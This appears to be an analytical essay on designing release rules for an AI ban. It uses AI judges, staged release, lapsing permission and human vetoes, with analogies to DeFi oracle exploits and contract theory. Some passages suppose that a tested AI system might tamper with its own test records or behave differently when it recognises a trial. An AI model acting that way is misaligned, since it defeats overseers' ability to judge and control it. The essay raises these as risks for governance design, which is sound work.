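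The models that Wen and colleagues tested usually gave the same answer when asked again, which suggests that errors would persist if the judge was given the same evidence each time. Using new evidence and a different judge for the second check would help more than running the first judge again.

Stricter rules also delay safe systems. If each of three judges wrongly refuses a safe system 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one refuses at about 14% of checks. The delay matters little if the developer can apply again three months later. But if one judge makes the same mistake every time, a rule that requires all three to agree would keep the ban in place until someone replaced that judge.

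### Differences that make a false release worse

Financial losses are limited to what the contracts hold or can borrow. Victims sometimes recover money, but the chances fall quickly. Four days after the KelpDAO theft, BlockSec found that 46% of the proceeds had gone, or were going, to 103 different addresses. Published model weights would be even harder to recover, because no council can freeze a file on someone's private computer.

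The difference is smaller if the system stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. That would limit further harm, though it wouldn't undo a cyberattack or a disease the system had already helped someone create. How reversible a release is therefore depends largely on what it permits.

Finance has also had many chances to learn from its mistakes. The data site DefiLlama counted nearly 70 exploits of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter on record, according to Cryptonews' *$120 Million Exploit*. Lenders adopted averaged prices and borrowing limits after losses like those at bZx. But a ban on superintelligence might be lifted only once, leaving no second attempt.

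But experience has protected finance less than this suggests. The record number of exploits came six years after bZx, and Moonwell lost money to a manipulated token price as recently as August 2026. Accounts of past failures can also mislead. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a summary labelled as AI-generated that attributes the loss to faulty code Claude co-authored. This suggests the model played a larger part than the evidence supports, and a person or an AI judge relying on the summary would probably draw the wrong lesson.

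A regulator could safely test an AI judge for several years by giving its verdicts no legal effect, much as UMA's Truth Bot posted recommendations without settling any markets. People could then compare the verdicts with what the AI systems it judged later did. This would give good evidence about how the judge performs on today's systems, but weaker evidence about how it would perform on much more capable ones.

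Safety also has no market price that could expose a mistake, as cbETH's trading price did at Moonwell. The liquidators who profited from Moonwell's error revealed it within seconds, but a false release might produce no visible sign until the system caused harm.

Without a market, attackers at least have no price to manipulate. The regulator could provide some of the missing incentive to find errors by paying anyone who demonstrates dangerous behaviour in a system awaiting release. This would work for flaws that people can demonstrate, but a developer might offer the finder more money to keep quiet.

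The hardest difference to deal with is that the judged party may be more capable than the judge. A token can't study the oracle that prices it, but a developer can study the judge, and the AI system being tested might too. The KelpDAO thieves had access to LayerZero's systems for about six weeks, and LayerZero reports that they designed the altered software to delete itself and its logs after the attack. An AI system that could tamper with its own test records might leave records that looked complete.

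The developer might also have much more to gain than any thief in the table. In the inequality p × V > C, V could be a large share of the value of a company that investors price at over a trillion dollars. A cost of corruption that would deter Eisenberg would then be far too low to deter the developer.

Unlike a lender that reads a price, the judge can demand the system's weights and complete records, repeat a test thousands of times, and refuse any claim that the developer can't support step by step. These advantages could make up for a moderate gap in ability between the judge and the system, if a dangerous system leaves traces that a weaker judge can recognise. Nobody knows whether dangerous systems far more capable than people will leave such traces.

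### Differences that make a ban easier to protect

Unlike a lender, a regulator doesn't need an answer within minutes, so it could wait a year between a favourable verdict and the release. In most of the cases in the table, someone noticed the problem within a week, so even a much shorter wait would have helped.

But if the system is safe, waiting deprives people of whatever it could have done for them, which might include new medicines. If some countries are outside the ban, their developers can use the year to catch up. An attacker can also use the time, as one did during the six weeks at LayerZero.

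A regulator can also decide who may apply. Almost anyone can call a smart contract without giving a name, but a law could accept applications only from licensed developers who sign statements about how they trained their systems. That would leave fewer outsiders watching, and outsiders have helped in past cases. Members of a French climate association spotted the first Paris spike the same evening, and an outside developer traced Supra's late repair from public ledgers.

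When the parties can be identified, the law can also make them pay for errors. *Smart Contract Accountability Problems* (Ter-Martirosyan, 2025) proposes that oracles should be liable by default when bad data makes a smart contract go wrong. In the article's example, two people bet on a horse race, and the oracle takes the result from a single website that names the wrong winner. The oracle would be liable because it didn't check another source. If an oracle could show that it had worked correctly, the contract's developers would be liable instead.

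This might have made a difference at KelpDAO. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* quotes LayerZero's admission that it "didn't police" what its verifier was securing. If LayerZero had expected to pay for a $292 million loss, it would have had a strong reason to check.

Liability would be less effective for an AI judge. No operator could pay for a catastrophe, so once damages were large enough to bankrupt the operator, greater harm would add no further deterrent. For smaller harms, liability might make the judge too cautious, because an operator that pays for every false release but nothing for a wrong refusal does best by refusing every application.

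The public can also check the evidence for relaxing a ban. A regulator could publish the developer's evidence and take objections for months, whereas a price feed updates too quickly for anyone to object to each value. But developers could use the published material to train their systems for the next test, and some evidence, such as a working method for an attack, would be dangerous to publish. The regulator could publish the criteria and results, draw the test questions from a secret pool, and let only vetted reviewers see the dangerous material. Those reviewers would have to be numerous and independent enough to replace the public.

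### What the cases suggest for the design of a release

A long delay helps only if someone uses it to examine the verdict. In the quarterly example, if reviewers catch nine false verdicts in ten before they take effect, the ten-year risk falls from 33% to about 4%. If they catch half, it falls to 18%. Reviewers will probably catch more if examining each verdict is their job and the law gives them access to the system. But they can't use the delay to find a flaw that appears only in actual use.

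Releasing a system in stages can reveal some of those flaws. A developer might first offer it to a few hundred vetted users, then to the public while still running it on the developer's own computers, and publish the weights only after a further decision, if at all. The early stages would limit the harm, much as a borrowing limit protects a lender.

Each stage also produces evidence, but less than it might seem. If a system completes a million independent tasks without serious harm, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below about three in a million. At 100 million tasks a day, a rate of three in a million would still mean 300 cases of serious harm daily. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way at every stage, but a system that recognises a trial might behave differently during it.

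Another option is permission that lapses unless someone renews it. Suppose the judge's errors in the quarterly example are independent. Under a rule that lifts the ban permanently, the dangerous system would be free for an average of 1.8 of the ten years. If each verdict covered only the next quarter, the average would be about five weeks. There would still be a 33% chance of at least one false permission, so lapsing permission would offer little protection if the system could do irreversible harm within a quarter. At a minimum, the rule would have to forbid the developer to publish the weights.

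With permission that lapses, the restriction also returns if nobody acts, as the sanctions on Iran did under snapback. This is safer than a release that stands by default, but it would make the system less useful. A hospital couldn't rely on software that might stop working because a regulator was late with its paperwork. Officials could also restore the ban just by failing to act.

The law could let an AI judge tighten a restriction but require people to agree before relaxing it. The judge's refusal would then be binding, while a favourable verdict would only send the case to a committee. Moonwell's emergency powers were similarly one-sided.

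False alarms also do harm. At Aave, a wrongly set automatic limit forced the sale of collateral from 34 accounts. A company could try to stop a rival's product by planting evidence that would trigger the restriction. To reduce this danger, the law could end an automatic suspension after a few weeks unless the committee confirms it. But then the restriction would loosen if the committee failed to act. The emergency limits in MIRI's draft treaty have the same weakness.

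Judges would share fewer errors if they used different kinds of evidence. In the example with three judges, reducing the shared error from 0.2% to 0.05% of checks would lower the ten-year risk from 8% to about 2%. The judges could come from different companies, but different evidence may matter more. One judge might study test results, another the model's internal workings, and a third reports from an earlier stage of release. Sources this different will disagree more often, and the law has to specify what happens when one is missing. LayerZero's verifier kept working without its flooded nodes, but a release rule should treat a missing source as a reason to wait.

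Finally, people could hold a veto over any release. This would deal with cases the tests' drafters didn't foresee, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra did. But the veto holders would become targets, like the members of Drift's Security Council whom thieves tricked.

The holders could also abuse the power themselves. BlockSec approves of the freeze at Arbitrum but points out that governance norms, not code, limit the council's power. It recommends that such bodies set out in advance when they may act, how far their powers reach, how long emergency measures last and how they will account for them afterwards. Courts may provide a further check, since COIN360 reports that Arbitrum's recovery plan for the frozen money faced a court challenge.

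The number of people needed for a veto affects both dangers. Suppose five people share a veto, and each has a 10% chance of acting for improper reasons in a given case. If any one of them can block a release, the chance that at least one does so improperly is about 41%. If blocking takes three votes, the chance that three or more act improperly is below 1%. An outsider who wants a dangerous system released would also have to win over three people. These figures assume that the five act independently, which they wouldn't if one government appointed them all.

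### Flexible contracts and binding commitments

Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about how rigid a contract should be, and their arguments bear on how much of a release should be automatic. In the 2017 law review article *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, Sklaroff argues that ordinary contracts save money by being flexible in two ways. They can use vague terms such as "good faith", and the parties can choose not to enforce a term.

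Vague terms let the parties wait to define their obligations until they know more about what has happened, and a court can define them if the parties disagree. Discretion over enforcement helps to preserve a relationship. In one of Sklaroff's examples, a supplier sends poor goods and offers the customer an extra 60 days to pay. Under an ordinary contract, the two can agree to this by phone. A smart contract allows the change only if its code provides for it. Otherwise, the parties have to write a new contract.

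Sklaroff also describes a dispute between Ripple and R3, two blockchain companies that had used an ordinary contract. R3 agreed to help bring Ripple's product to banks and to negotiate a longer partnership. In return, it received an option to buy 5 billion of Ripple's XRP tokens at $0.0085 each. By September 2017 the tokens were trading at about $0.20, so 5 billion of them were worth about $1 billion. Ripple claimed that R3 hadn't negotiated in good faith, and the companies sued each other.

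An automatic contract would have let R3 take the tokens even if it had made no effort. Sklaroff argues that Ripple would hardly have accepted this without first defining every duty R3 had, which was impossible. The case supports his point about drafting, but it also shows a risk of vague terms, since the companies put off deciding what "good faith" meant until a billion dollars depended on the answer.

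"Safe" is the same kind of term. Nobody today can list every test that a system built in 2040 should pass, so a ban with a fixed list would probably have the wrong tests by then. Sklaroff's argument therefore supports leaving the term open to later interpretation.

He wrote before language models could plausibly attempt to interpret such terms. One of his objections was that the nodes of a blockchain would need a costly amount of background information to agree on what a vague term meant. An outside AI judge weakens this objection because it could read the background and report a single answer. His point about enforcement remains, because even an AI that interprets a term well doesn't give the parties a chance to choose not to apply it in the circumstances.

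Holden and Malani (2019) make the case for commitment in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* They are concerned with hold-up, in which one party spends money because of a contract and the other then demands better terms. In a case from around 1900, the Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents a salmon. Once the association had taken them to Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents.

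One court upheld the new terms, but an appeals court overturned that decision. Holden and Malani argue that courts often can't tell whether circumstances have really changed or one party is exploiting the other. They suggest that parties agree in advance on rules for renegotiation and put the penalties for violations in a smart contract, where neither the parties nor a court could easily undo them. Both had consulted for a blockchain start-up when they wrote the paper, and Malani also advised a blockchain company, though they say neither role bears on the question.

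A developer or country that accepts an AI ban could be in the association's position, because it gives up its research first and whoever controls its release from the ban can then ask for more. Iran had a similar worry about a veto on sanctions relief. A developer could also hold up a government by waiting until the government depended on its systems and then demanding early release from the ban. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to stop promising the strictest safeguards unilaterally shows how easily someone can revise a commitment that nobody else can enforce.

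Holden and Malani's solution doesn't transfer fully to a ban. Their rules work best when both parties know the relevant facts but can't easily prove them to a court. The right penalties can then give each party a reason to tell the truth, although Holden and Malani concede that the rules are less effective without this shared knowledge. The developer of an advanced AI system might sincerely believe that it is safe and be wrong, in which case a penalty for lying would not reveal the danger.

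Molina-Jimenez and Felizia (2024), in *On the use of smart hybrid contracts to provide flexibility*, propose combining monitoring and enforcing contracts for laws that computers help to apply. A monitoring contract records what people do and leaves any judgment for later, while an enforcing contract intervenes to prevent a breach. They would use enforcement only where prevention is strictly necessary. A hybrid contract would also stop at certain points and wait for a person or a committee, especially before a decision with irreversible effects. One of their examples is a contract that carries out prison sentences but first asks people whether a sentence is fair.

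For an AI ban, this supports enforcing the restriction automatically but requiring human consent to lift it. Preventing the use of a dangerous system may be strictly necessary, and releasing it may be irreversible. But the proposal doesn't deal with people who like being in charge of the ban. It doesn't specify how the committee should reach a decision, and the contract would wait indefinitely if the committee never reached one. This would be an opportunity for hold-up in Holden and Malani's sense.

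A law could reduce that opportunity by making the procedure rigid and leaving the meaning of "safe" flexible. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2018), Sklaroff's summary of his article, predicts a similar structure for business, with a flexible master agreement and narrow automatic contracts beneath it. The law could require the committee to decide within, say, six months of a favourable verdict and to publish its reasons. If the committee missed the deadline, the case could pass automatically to a second body while the system stayed restricted. The second body could also refuse a release, but officials could no longer keep the ban in place by doing nothing.

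Even the rigid parts would depend on governments. Holden and Malani call government the biggest obstacle to their scheme, because courts or Congress could ban such contracts. They think this is unlikely because both parties want the terms when they sign and the financial industry values the technology. In an AI ban, the government would be a party to the commitment. A program could lift the legal restriction on schedule, but a government that controlled the chips and the police could impose a new one the next day. A promise of release would therefore be credible only if other states, courts or voters could punish the government for breaking it.
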